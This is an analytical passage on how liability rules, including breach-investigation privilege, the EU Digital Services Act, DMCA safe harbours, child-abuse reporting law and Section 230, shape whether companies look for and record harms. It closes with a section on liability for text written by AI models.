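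In 2020, a court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a report on how hackers had stolen data on about 100 million of its customers. The bank's law firm had arranged for the security company Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction, and Mandiant's full report covered what had gone wrong and how to fix it. The court ordered the disclosure because the bank had not shown that the report would have looked much different if no lawsuit had been expected. Mandiant had already been on retainer before the breach, and dozens of the bank's technical employees had received the report. In 2021 another court ordered the retail chain Rutter's to disclose its report, while a third protected an investigation for the hotel company Marriott, so lawyers could no longer predict whether a court would protect such an investigation.

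Many lawyers responded by making sure that there was no report to disclose. Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 23 lawyers, none of whom always encouraged investigators to write a report, and about half of whom routinely told them not to. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at most 25% did by the time of the interview. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups."

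When investigators do write a report, lawyers often edit it. One asked for no adjectives or adverbs. Several did not want written recommendations, because a client that followed only three out of nine would look negligent if one of the other six could have prevented the next attack. Lawyers were also less willing to allow a report when the client's security had been very poor, so the failures that others could learn the most from are the least likely to be documented.

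Many of the lawyers thought a spoken briefing was enough, but the investigators mostly disagreed. One pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses that a client needs to block, and that the employee who hears the advice may soon leave. IT managers also lose a document they could have used to ask for a bigger budget. Insurers pay for much of this work but often receive nothing in writing. To avoid this in insurance for AI agents, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before they settle major claims.

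Security testing before a breach is a useful comparison because courts rarely protect it from discovery. If companies avoided research for fear of creating evidence, they should run fewer of these tests. Schwarcz and colleagues found limited evidence of this. Most of the people they asked thought the benefit of preventing an attack far outweighed the legal risk, although some lawyers worried that certain clients were holding back. Lawyers did tone down the results, for example by removing bright red warnings. Companies have a strong reason to run these tests whatever the law says, because a successful attack harms them directly, whereas a chemical maker does not suffer the cancers its product causes.

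The researchers caution that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or exactly what causes it. They took notes instead of recording, and did not interview companies' own general counsel. Some law firms handle thousands of breaches a year at low rates, and may have other reasons to skip the report. Still, lawyers have little to gain by telling researchers that they keep findings off paper to defeat future plaintiffs, so their accounts are fairly credible.

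The pressure has probably not eased since the interviews. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) summarizes an article by two lawyers at Greenberg Traurig. It traces the narrowing of protection through another ruling in 2023 and repeats their advice to assume that privilege will not cover communications with forensic investigators. The lawyers also report that lawsuits over breaches have increased sharply since 2020, possibly because a California privacy law lets victims claim $100 to $750 each.

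### Three different effects

A company's files may contain no study of a harm because nobody did the research, because nobody wrote it down, or because the company hid or destroyed the records. Wagner's account of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device made by A.H. Robins, includes all three. A senior scientist at Robins admitted in a memo that the company had too little animal data on the device's long-term safety. After employees raised concerns that its string could carry bacteria into the uterus, a staff scientist examined 303 used strings and found defects in all but 35. His boss later swore that there were no written records of the work. Robins also never gave doctors the results of a two-year baboon study in which one of eight animals died and three of ten suffered a perforated uterus.

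| | Less research | Research not written down | Written research hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner | Suggestive, but other causes are possible | One example, the Dalkon Shield strings | Several documented cases |
| Ben-Shahar | Predicted by a model, not tested | Not studied | Not studied |
| Galasso and Luo | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | Limited evidence | Strong support | Some support, since lawyers often refuse to share documents with insurers and regulators |

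The evidence that liability is the motive is also uneven. Breach lawyers said they avoid written reports because of lawsuits. For companies that hid research, Wagner cites notes of a meeting at the asbestos company Johns-Manville, where executives, fearing compensation claims and lawsuits, decided not to tell sick employees exactly what was wrong with them. Companies that do no research seldom leave a record of their reasons. Johnson & Johnson may have feared what a study of infections would find, but it may also have thought the study unnecessary or too expensive.

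Even Wagner's figures on untested chemicals could partly reflect secrecy. The National Research Council counted the information it could find, and noted that manufacturers and trade associations held data unavailable elsewhere. Wagner doubted that secret research was widespread, because companies caught with damaging studies had faced such heavy penalties. The inference is reasonable, but those penalties would also give a company a strong reason to hide a damaging study.

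## Liability that begins with knowledge: notices, copyright and child abuse material

Manufacturers are liable for products they made themselves, but a company that hosts other people's posts is often liable for an illegal post only if it learns about the post and leaves it up. European law on illegal content works this way, as much of US copyright law did for a long time. US law on child sexual abuse material also depends on knowledge, but it requires a company that learns of such material to report it. None of these laws requires a company to search for illegal material.

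### The European hosting rule

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host keeps its safe harbour unless it has actual knowledge of illegal content and fails to remove or block it expeditiously. For damages claims, a host must also act once it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent, which brings the test closer to constructive knowledge. If a host loses the safe harbour, each country's ordinary law, such as its defamation law, determines whether the host is liable.

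The knowledge has to concern particular content. According to the Act's preamble, a host does not acquire it merely by being generally aware that people also use its service to store illegal material. A company could therefore estimate that 2% of the videos on its app are illegal without losing its safe harbour for the ones it has not identified. If its reviewers based the estimate on a random sample of 10,000 videos, they would find about 200 illegal ones, and the company would have to remove only those.

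Hosts used to worry that they might lose their safe harbour if they actively moderated their services. Under Article 7, a host keeps it even if it voluntarily searches for illegal content, as long as it does so diligently and in good faith. But Article 7 does not cover what the search finds. A host that identifies 500 illegal videos and leaves 100 up has actual knowledge of those 100. It is less clear whether a company "knows" about a video that software has flagged but no employee has reviewed. A host with too few moderators to review the flags therefore still has a reason not to switch the software on.

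Article 8 bars governments and courts from imposing a general obligation to monitor content or look for signs of illegal activity. It still allows narrower orders. In 2019, under the previous version of the rule, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove posts identical to one already found illegal. The ban on general monitoring protects users' privacy and speech, but it also means a host can lawfully know very little about what it stores.

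### One notice and the numbers it produces

Suppose a woman discovers that a former partner has posted an intimate video of her on a video app, which is a crime in her country. The Act requires the app to give her an electronic form where she can state why the video is illegal, where exactly it is, who she is, and whether she believes in good faith that her report is accurate. The app confirms receipt. If a diligent host could tell from her notice that the video is illegal, without a detailed legal examination, the company now has actual knowledge of that video and must act expeditiously.

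A moderator removes it. The company informs the woman and sends the uploader a statement of reasons. It also submits the statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The uploader can complain, and the company must then reconsider. All but small companies must publish totals at least once a year, and the notice counts toward several of them.

| Step | What the company must count |
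|---|---|
| The notice arrives | Notices by type of alleged illegal content, and how many came from "trusted flaggers", organisations whose notices get priority |
| The company decides | Median time to act, and how many notices it processed by automated means |
| The video comes down | Actions taken, split between those based on the law and those based on the company's own terms |
| The uploader complains | Complaints, the grounds for them, median time to a decision, and how many decisions the company reversed |

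Totals of illegal content are hard to interpret because companies can remove material under either the law or their own terms. A moderator who can remove a video under the app's nudity rule does not need to decide whether it is a crime, so the video may never be counted as illegal.

These figures mostly measure how the company handles complaints. They leave out how many people watched the video before it came down and how many copies remain at other addresses. If the woman never finds the video, she sends no notice and none of the figures changes. A fall in notices could mean that there is less illegal content or that the form has become harder to find. To tell which, the company would need something like prevalence, an estimate of the share of views that went to content breaking its own rules. Estimating that involves sampling what people watch, which Articles 6 to 8 do not require.

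Lawful content that hurts people is even less visible to companies. If a father reports a video that encourages his daughter to starve herself, and the video is legal in his country, the company can close the notice without learning of anything illegal. A teenager who loses sleep to autoplay cannot use the form, since no single video is to blame. The Act's separate duty to assess systemic risks covers some of these harms, but only on the largest platforms.

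### Copyright owners who do the searching

The US notice system for copyright dates from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, sets out the conditions in section 512. A host must remove material when a copyright owner sends a notice, or when it learns of an infringement or of facts that make one apparent. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It also needs a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". Internet access providers need such a policy too, but have nothing to take down. The statute does not require any of these companies to monitor its service or, unlike the Digital Services Act, to publish how many notices it receives.

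Companies have redesigned products to avoid knowing about infringement. Napster, an early file-sharing service, kept a central index of the songs on its users' computers. In 2001 a federal appeals court concluded that Napster would probably be liable, partly because it had not used the index to find and block infringing songs. As Ochoa recounts, Grokster and StreamCast tried to avoid similar liability with file-sharing software that did not rely on a central index. The design left them with less information and less control, but in 2005 the Supreme Court still let the case against them proceed because of evidence that they had promoted their software for piracy.

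The media company Viacom sued YouTube in 2007 for at least $1 billion, arguing that YouTube knew infringement was widespread and had deliberately avoided learning which clips were involved. Its evidence included surveys in which YouTube employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of streams contained copyrighted material, though some of that material was there with the owner's permission. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that such estimates were not enough by themselves to show that YouTube knew of specific infringing clips. It accepted that wilful blindness could count as knowledge under section 512, but only if the company had blinded itself to specific infringements. A broader rule would have amounted to a duty to monitor. The court sent the case back because some internal messages mentioned particular shows. The trial judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the parties settled a year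 later.

YouTube therefore kept its safe harbour despite the surveys, although it could have lost it if it had listed infringing clips and left them online. This qualifies the prediction that companies whose liability begins with knowledge will do little research. The law gives them a reason to avoid identifying individual items, but much less reason to avoid compiling statistics. Still, Viacom obtained the surveys and used them in a seven-year lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer might have preferred that nobody had run them.

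Copyright owners can make the notice system work without the host's help because they lose money to piracy and can pay to detect it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) describes how Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor to trace illegal song-sharing to particular internet connections. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent 163,148 notices to Cox, an internet provider with some six million subscribers. Cox recorded the notices by account, sent a warning after the second, and then suspended service in stages. After 13 notices, a subscriber could lose service altogether.

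Both sides used the resulting records. Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement during the period, but hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of identified infringement. That figure covers only identified infringement, so Cox might have counted a subscriber who learned to hide from MarkMonitor as a success. A jury found Cox liable and awarded $1 billion.

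Under the law that the lower courts applied, a provider needed records of repeat infringers to run a termination policy and qualify for the safe harbour. If it did not enforce the policy, the same records were evidence that it had knowingly served infringers. Cox could not use the safe harbour because an appeals court had ruled in 2018, in a case brought by the music company BMG, that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy. The evidence in that case also showed that Cox had deleted notices from another enforcement firm without reading them.

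The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the verdict against Cox in March 2026. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve known infringers is not enough. Sony objected that the safe harbour would then have no effect, since providers would not need protection from liability they did not face. The Court answered that the 1998 Act created defences and did not itself make anyone liable for serving known infringers.

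After *Cox*, a log of repeat infringers is less useful and less dangerous to an access provider. It still has some value because the safe harbour also protects against vicarious liability, which the court did not address. A company can be vicariously liable without knowing about the infringement if it has control over it and gains a direct financial benefit from it. The appeals court had already found that Cox received no such benefit. A video host that sells advertising next to pirated clips faces a greater risk of vicarious liability, so it has more reason to keep tracking its users.

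It is unclear how far the decision extends beyond internet providers. Ochoa reads the majority as rejecting a standard that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, under which a party was liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. Two justices agreed that Cox was not liable but objected to the new rule. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability", according to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that the ruling will probably also affect a similar suit in which music companies want up to $2.6 billion from Verizon.

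For access providers, the law has moved from liability based on knowledge to something close to immunity. If legal incentives drive tracking, these companies should now spend less on it. Outsiders may have trouble checking whether they do, because section 512 never required anyone to publish the counts.

### Reporting child abuse material without a duty to search

Section 2258A of the US criminal code requires providers to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse that passes them on to the police. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of disclosures by 15 technology firms, points out that providers do not have to scan for such material. The statute explicitly rules out any such duty, partly for a constitutional reason.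 If the government compelled companies to search, courts might treat them as its agents and exclude evidence they had found without a warrant.

Many companies search for child abuse material even though, as with the duty to report product hazards, a company that never looks will have little to report. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts almost 21.2 million reports from companies in 2025, and *Briefly*, an NCMEC policy paper, states that companies discover most incidents proactively and voluntarily. They have good reason to look, since users and advertisers abhor this material and software can compare each upload with digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known images at little expense. Finding a match also carries little legal risk, because federal law limits companies' liability for making the reports. A duty that begins with knowledge seems to discourage searching much less when acting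 on that knowledge puts little burden on the company.

Companies vary widely in how much they search. More than 2,000 have registered to make reports, but just over 300 made any in 2025, and five of those accounted for over 75% of the total. The Washington Times (2026) reports that eight companies submitted 17 million reports. NCMEC shares its list of hashes with only 78 companies. Some of the others may have nothing to find, or may use another list.

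The number of reports a company makes depends heavily on how hard it looks for abuse material. In 2023 Google made about 1.47 million reports and Apple made 267, a gap far too large to be explained by differences in how much abuse material their customers had. In 2025 Amazon's AI services division submitted more than 1.1 million reports after detecting possible abuse material in data for training AI models. An AI developer that trained on similar data without scanning it would have reported none. NCMEC found that Amazon's reports contained no information that could help identify an offender or a victim, so they were of little use to investigators.

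Changes in the law can have the same effect as a new search. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty to report to cover the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. According to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*, trafficking reports rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025. Trafficking itself is very unlikely to have grown tenfold in a year, and NCMEC attributes the increase to the new law.

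The totals also include copies. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted in 2025 were unique, and pictures of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Section 2258A lets providers decide most of what a report contains, and more than 10% of company reports contained too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence happened. Most reports from the video-call company Zoom, the chatbot maker Character Technologies and Elon Musk's xAI had this problem, although xAI's improved in early 2026.

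A company can also reduce its count by changing its product. End-to-end encryption prevents anyone except the sender and the recipient from reading a message, so the provider cannot scan it on its servers. NZ Herald quotes a critic who blamed encryption for a fall in Facebook's reports and accused technology companies of choosing "not to see illegal behaviour". A company may adopt encryption solely because it protects users from criminals and governments, but the effect on the count is the same.

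### When Europe interrupted the scanning

On 21 December 2020 an EU law protecting the confidentiality of communications began to apply to messaging and webmail services, with no exception for companies that scanned messages for child abuse. NCMEC (2022) found that reports concerning the EU fell by 46% in the first three weeks and by 58% over 18 weeks. The annual figures also show a drop.

| | 2020 | 2021 | Change |
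|---|---|---|---|
| All CyberTipline reports | 21,751,085 | 29,397,681 | +35% |
| Reports made available to EU countries | 1,046,350 | 555,831 | −47% |
| Files in those EU reports | 4,265,151 | 1,783,478 | −58% |

Reports of child abuse material in Europe fell by half over Christmas without a matching fall in abuse. The most likely explanation is that Facebook stopped scanning for it, though NCMEC acknowledges that other factors may affect the numbers. *When will Facebook resume its measures* (2021), by the children's charity network ECPAT, describes how Facebook decided that scanning had become unlawful and stopped on the day the rules changed, while Microsoft and Google continued. Facebook had been making more than 90% of company reports worldwide. A temporary exemption took effect in August 2021, but ECPAT was still asking in October when Facebook would resume.

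That exemption expired on 3 April 2026 because EU lawmakers could not agree on an extension in time. This time Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap kept scanning, which lawyers thought increased the risk of legal challenges (Tar, 2026, *Platforms face EU legal ‘gray zone’*). Germany's federal police had predicted a drastic fall in reports, but the monthly figures dipped only slightly and remained above 10,000 (Meister, 2026, *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*). The police said the numbers often fluctuated and they could not establish a link with the lapse.

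These figures cover one country for a few weeks, but they are more credible than the claim in EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* that Europe was missing up to 55,000 reports a day. That would be about 20 million a year, close to the CyberTipline's worldwide total. In both lapses, the number of reports seems to have depended less on the law than on whether Meta kept scanning.

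The permission to scan is back, and runs from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028 according to IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety*, a campaign page by a British charity that finds and removes abuse images. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) allows scanning but does not require it, and excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted messages. A person must confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown image before the company reports it.

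Companies that use the permission must publish annual reports, in a standard form, on how much data they processed, how many cases they found and how often their technology was wrong. Under the earlier exemption, companies' reports on the data they processed "varied substantially", according to an official review on the website EU Monitor.

Error figures are badly needed because even the authorities disagree about how many reports are useful. According to Meister, about half of the reports in Germany have no criminal relevance. A Swiss police spokesperson said that just under 10% of the reports received in one year were criminally relevant. NCMEC reviewed the images itself and estimated that at least 63% of the image-based referrals showed graphic abuse. The new rules will produce error rates only for companies that scan, so a company that stops scanning will have none to publish.

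EU lawmakers are still negotiating a permanent law. The version that the Commission proposed in 2022 would have let authorities order companies to search.

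## Section 230: immunity for hosting other people's content

Section 230 gives American hosts immunity, so they can usually leave a defamatory post up for years, however many complaints they receive, while a European host that learns of such a post must act or risk losing its safe harbour. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after two court decisions had given online services a reason not to read what their users wrote.

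### Why it was safer not to look

*Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) concerned Rumorville, a newsletter that the online service CompuServe carried but did not edit. Another firm managed the forum where it appeared, and CompuServe had no chance to read it before it went online. The court compared CompuServe to a library or a newsstand. According to a digest by Internet Library, such a distributor could be liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the defamatory statements, and Cubby had no evidence that CompuServe did.

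CompuServe's competitor Prodigy sold itself as a family service. Its software screened every post for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" enforced its guidelines and could delete messages. When an unidentified user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, the firm sued Prodigy. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Justice Ain (1995) ruled that Prodigy's control over content made it a publisher, which can be liable for a defamatory statement without knowing about it. Prodigy objected that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, far too many to review by hand. Some people feared that other services would give up screening, but Ain thought customers might pay enough for a controlled service to cover the extra liability.

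Suppose 100 of the messages posted in a day are defamatory. Under these two rulings, a service that screens nothing is liable for none of them until it has reason to know about them, while a service that screens messages and catches 99 is liable for the one it missed.

*Stratton Oakmont* was only a trial court's decision, but it alarmed Congress. The law professor Franks (2024) testified to a House committee that Representative Chris Cox had called it "backward". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*, Cox and Ron Wyden co-sponsored the new law so that services could take down offensive material without becoming liable for what remained.

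### What the statute protects

Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating an online service, or one of its users, as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that in good faith removes material it finds objectionable. It also protects companies that supply filtering tools.

Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, has no effect on federal criminal law, communications privacy law or intellectual property law, which is why Viacom could sue YouTube over pirated clips. Companies also remain liable for content they create or develop, even in part. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains that some courts ask whether the company "materially contributed" to what makes the content illegal. Within these limits the protection is broad, and courts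 have used it to dismiss claims of negligence, housing discrimination and cyberstalking as well as defamation.

Section 230 requires a company only to tell new customers that parental control products are on the market. It does not require the company to moderate content, answer complaints or count anything.

A case against AOL soon tested whether a company kept its immunity after someone complained about a post. Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone used an AOL bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with tasteless slogans about it, and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts. Within a week he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He phoned AOL repeatedly, but new advertisements kept appearing. He sued, arguing that (c)(1) mentioned only publishers, so AOL could still be liable as a distributor once it knew about the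 posts, as CompuServe could have been.

Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997), in *Zeran v. America Online*, rejected this argument, reasoning that a distributor is a kind of publisher. He also predicted that if notices made services liable, they would delete whatever anyone complained about, since they could be sued for keeping a post but not for removing it. They would also stop investigating, because screening "would only lead to notice of potentially defamatory material more frequently". Courts across the country adopted *Zeran*'s rule, which rests partly on the idea that liability for knowledge discourages companies from looking for harm.

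FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, a lawyer's critique, argues that Wilkinson read a broad free-speech purpose into a provision that Congress wrote to encourage screening.

After *Zeran*, a host that searched for defamatory posts and left some up was no more liable for them than if it had never searched. This removed the penalty for searching, but hosts also faced no penalty for failing to search, since even a host that ignored every complaint was immune.

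### What companies did with the immunity

Defenders of Section 230 think companies left free to moderate will do so in ways that suit their users. The law professor Eric Goldman says the immunity has led to a wide range of online communities that people can choose from, some tightly controlled and others almost unregulated.

Some companies have also measured harmful content when no American law required it. In May 2018 Facebook began publishing prevalence figures. It estimated that in the first quarter of that year, 7 to 9 of every 10,000 content views were of nudity or sexual content that broke its rules, and 22 to 27 were of graphic violence. YouTube published a similar measure in 2021, estimating that 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views in late 2020 were of videos that broke its rules. A company liable for everything it knew about would have had more reason to hesitate before sampling its users'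 posts for violations.

The figures are weaker evidence for the immunity than they seem. Section 230 was 22 years old when Facebook published its first estimates, and by then the company was under heavy political pressure and Germany had begun to require reports on complaints about illegal content. Facebook also chose the rules, the categories and the timing, and it published no prevalence figure for hate speech until late 2020. Prevalence also leaves out harms, such as a teenager's lost sleep, that come from content the rules permit.

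Critics argue that the immunity lets companies spend too little on moderation. Verveer (2023), in *Content Moderation in the United States and Europe*, compares harmful posts to pollution, because much of the damage falls on people who are not the company's customers. Without liability, a platform's spending on moderation depends on what its users and advertisers want. According to a California State Assembly document, the law has also excused technology companies from responsibility for their own design decisions, a protection that physical businesses do not have.

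Verveer's evidence is mainly examples, such as incitement to violence and foreign interference in elections, and he concedes that nobody can calculate the law's costs or benefits without arbitrary assumptions. Both sides agree that under immunity, commercial motives determine how much a company looks for harms. Those motives seem adequate for nudity and gore, which repel advertisers, but they are much less adequate for harms that come from people using the product more.

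### Sex trafficking and the return of knowledge

The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), enacted in April 2018, made a website's knowledge matter again in some sex trafficking cases. It removed the immunity from certain civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, and from state prosecutions over promoting or facilitating prostitution. In a 2022 case against Reddit, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that trafficking victims could use the exception only if the website itself had broken the federal trafficking law. A website that merely helped traffickers must have had actual knowledge, not just constructive knowledge, which means that it should have known.

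FOSTA left the protection for good-faith removals in place, so a site could delete suspicious advertisements freely. But a record showing that it had found an advertisement and left it up could help prove knowledge. If Wilkinson's theory is right, sites would have responded by deleting more and investigating less.

Craigslist took the simpler step of closing its American personal ads in March 2018, after the bill passed Congress, explaining that it could not put its other services at risk. This left it with no personal ads to screen or know about. *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* (Vinals Musquera, Hickey and colleagues, 2025) describes a later bill motivated by concerns that some smaller sites had also shut down, including ones that sex workers had used to screen clients.

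This fits the prediction that liability based on knowledge makes hosts remove lawful material along with the unlawful. It is weaker evidence about research, because a host that closes a service no longer has to decide whether to look for harm there. The effect of liability based on knowledge is also hard to isolate in this case. FOSTA created a new federal crime as well as exposing sites to lawsuits, and executives may fear prison more than damages. Federal authorities also seized Backpage, the best-known site for such advertisements, under existing laws days before FOSTA took effect.

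The law probably reduced what the police could find out. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that prosecutors had brought only one case under the new criminal provision. It also found that investigators had more trouble gathering evidence, partly because sites had moved abroad. A 2024 bill would have required federal agencies to study the law's effects on sex workers and on trafficking investigations, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress.

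### Claims about a company's own conduct

Courts have narrowed the immunity further by deciding that some claims do not concern other people's content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of young men who died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. They alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for going over 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product, and Snap could have made the filter safer without editing anyone's posts.

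The parents also alleged that Snap had plenty of warning, including news articles, a petition and earlier crashes. Such warnings help to show what a reasonable company would have known and done, which matters in a negligent design claim. They would have made no difference if the parents had sued over users' posts, as Zeran's case showed.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia went further, holding that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a video because the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. A ten-year-old girl had died after copying the "blackout challenge" video, which TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. One judge would have relied instead on the allegation that TikTok knew the videos were killing children and kept distributing them, which is close to the argument Zeran lost. Earlier that year, the Congressional Research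 Service had found that most courts still protected "neutral" algorithms, which treat the disputed content like any other. If other courts follow *Anderson*, companies will lose immunity for their recommendation systems, which they already test constantly for their effect on viewing time.

### Dismissal before discovery

A defendant that wins on Section 230 at the start of a case usually does not have to hand over its internal records. In *Zeran*, for example, the court assumed that everything in the complaint was true and still ruled for AOL. The two sides disagreed about when AOL had taken down the first post, but the court did not need to settle the question, and its ruling contains no findings about how AOL handled complaints. Many later cases have ended just as early. The immunity is therefore part of the reason that court records contain little evidence of what hosts knew, and the lack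 of evidence does not show that they knew little.

On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit's decision in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* made it harder for companies to get out of lawsuits early. Thousands of plaintiffs, including states and school districts, accuse Meta and other companies of designing social media to be addictive. The trial judge had ruled that Section 230 barred claims about some features but not others. Meta and TikTok appealed immediately, arguing that Section 230 protected them from being sued and that they would lose that protection if the case went to trial.

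The judges unanimously dismissed the appeals. They held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give a company a right to avoid the lawsuit, so Meta can appeal after a final judgment like most other defendants. They contrasted it with an antitrust statute in which Congress expressly granted a right to avoid "the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial". The only other federal appeals court to have decided the question directly reached the same conclusion in 2016.

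After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, a trial judge can still dismiss a case on Section 230 grounds before discovery, but if the judge refuses, the company can no longer count on an immediate appeal to stop the case. The ruling also left open which design features the immunity covers, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 2,400 federal suits could go ahead and that Meta, which had already lost jury verdicts in state courts, failed to get the first federal trial paused.

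Defenders of the immunity consider early dismissal its main benefit. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, argues that the threat of litigation alone would make many websites remove lawful posts. He cites Jeff Kosseff, a historian of the statute, who disputes the Ninth Circuit's account of how Congress drafted it. The digital rights group EFF adds that in 2008 a larger panel of the same court read Section 230 as protecting websites from long legal battles as well as from liability. Legal costs are the greatest worry for small forums, which may give in to a complaint because they cannot afford a lawyer. For Meta, legal costs may matter less than the disclosure of its own documents, including studies from years when it may have expected judges to dismiss such claims.

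### The Buffalo ruling

Other plaintiffs still lose before discovery. In a 2026 suit against Meta, a Ninth Circuit panel criticised Section 230 but applied it, and rejected the plaintiffs' argument that Myanmar law, which has no such immunity, should govern. A commentary, *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, objects that the panel raised the issue itself.

New York's highest court dismissed a more prominent set of cases in November 2026. In 2022 a gunman who believed in the racist "Great Replacement" theory had killed ten people in Buffalo. Victims and their families sued social media companies, alleging that they had radicalised him, partly through addictive design. According to *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026), the court cleared Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan under Section 230 because the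 complaints had not identified any addictive features of their services. It cleared Meta, Google, YouTube and Reddit because the majority considered the gunman's decision to commit murder so extraordinary that it broke any causal link between the design of their platforms and the deaths.

A dismissal on causation affects measurement in much the same way as immunity, because the companies do not have to hand over their research. Even an internal study linking heavy use to extremism might not have saved these claims, because the majority treated the murders as too remote from the companies' design choices as a matter of law.

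The ruling gives companies little assurance about addiction claims, however. The court split 3-1-3, and the majority limited its decision to a case in which the platforms had allegedly harmed the gunman directly and the victims only indirectly. Judge Halligan, whose vote decided the case, agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged addictive design. She had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could connect a platform's design to young users' mental health.

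### Text written by an AI model

Section 230 protects a company only from liability for information that someone else provided. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it. A chatbot composes sentences that no user wrote, so its developer appears to be at least partly responsible for them. Cox and Wyden have said that their law does not cover generative AI, and Justice Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court argument in 2023. A witness at a 2026 Senate hearing argued that companies could face lawsuits over content they generate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal*.

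Section 230 arguably gives developers immunity for some of a model's outputs but not others. The statute's definitions include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and software that translates it. A model that reproduces a news article word for word, or translates a user's letter, does little more than that. If a user tells a chatbot to write that a named neighbour is a thief, the developer could also argue that the user supplied the defamatory part. But if the user asks only who the neighbour is and the model invents the theft, the developer has a much weaker claim to immunity.

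Immunity may also depend on who publishes the text. If a user posts a machine-written accusation on a social network, the network is still immune. If the network's own chatbot writes and posts the accusation, the network may count as the provider of that content and lose its immunity.

Without the immunity, a developer's testing records matter to its defence. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely said he was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds, partly because the company had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them. In other cases, including lawsuits over deaths that followed conversations with chatbots, plaintiffs may use similar records against the developer.

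### Where repeal stands

The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act*, which Republican Lindsey Graham and Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in December 2025, would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Questions Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Protecting Kids Online* listed it in 2026 as still awaiting consideration. A House bill from Harriet Hageman would end the immunity at the end of December 2026. The Epoch Times' *Lawmakers Parents Push to Make Suing Tech Firms Easier* reported that both bills were in committee. Full repeal looks unlikely soon, since senators at the hearing that Broadband Breakfast covered appeared to oppose it.

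If Section 230 were repealed, a plaintiff would still need another law to sue under. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, expect the First Amendment to block some claims over hosting speech, though fewer than Section 230 does now. The Congressional Research Service notes a prediction that some companies would respond by ending moderation, as *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont* once encouraged them to. A small forum without advertisers might do this, but the largest platforms probably would not, because their advertisers would leave.

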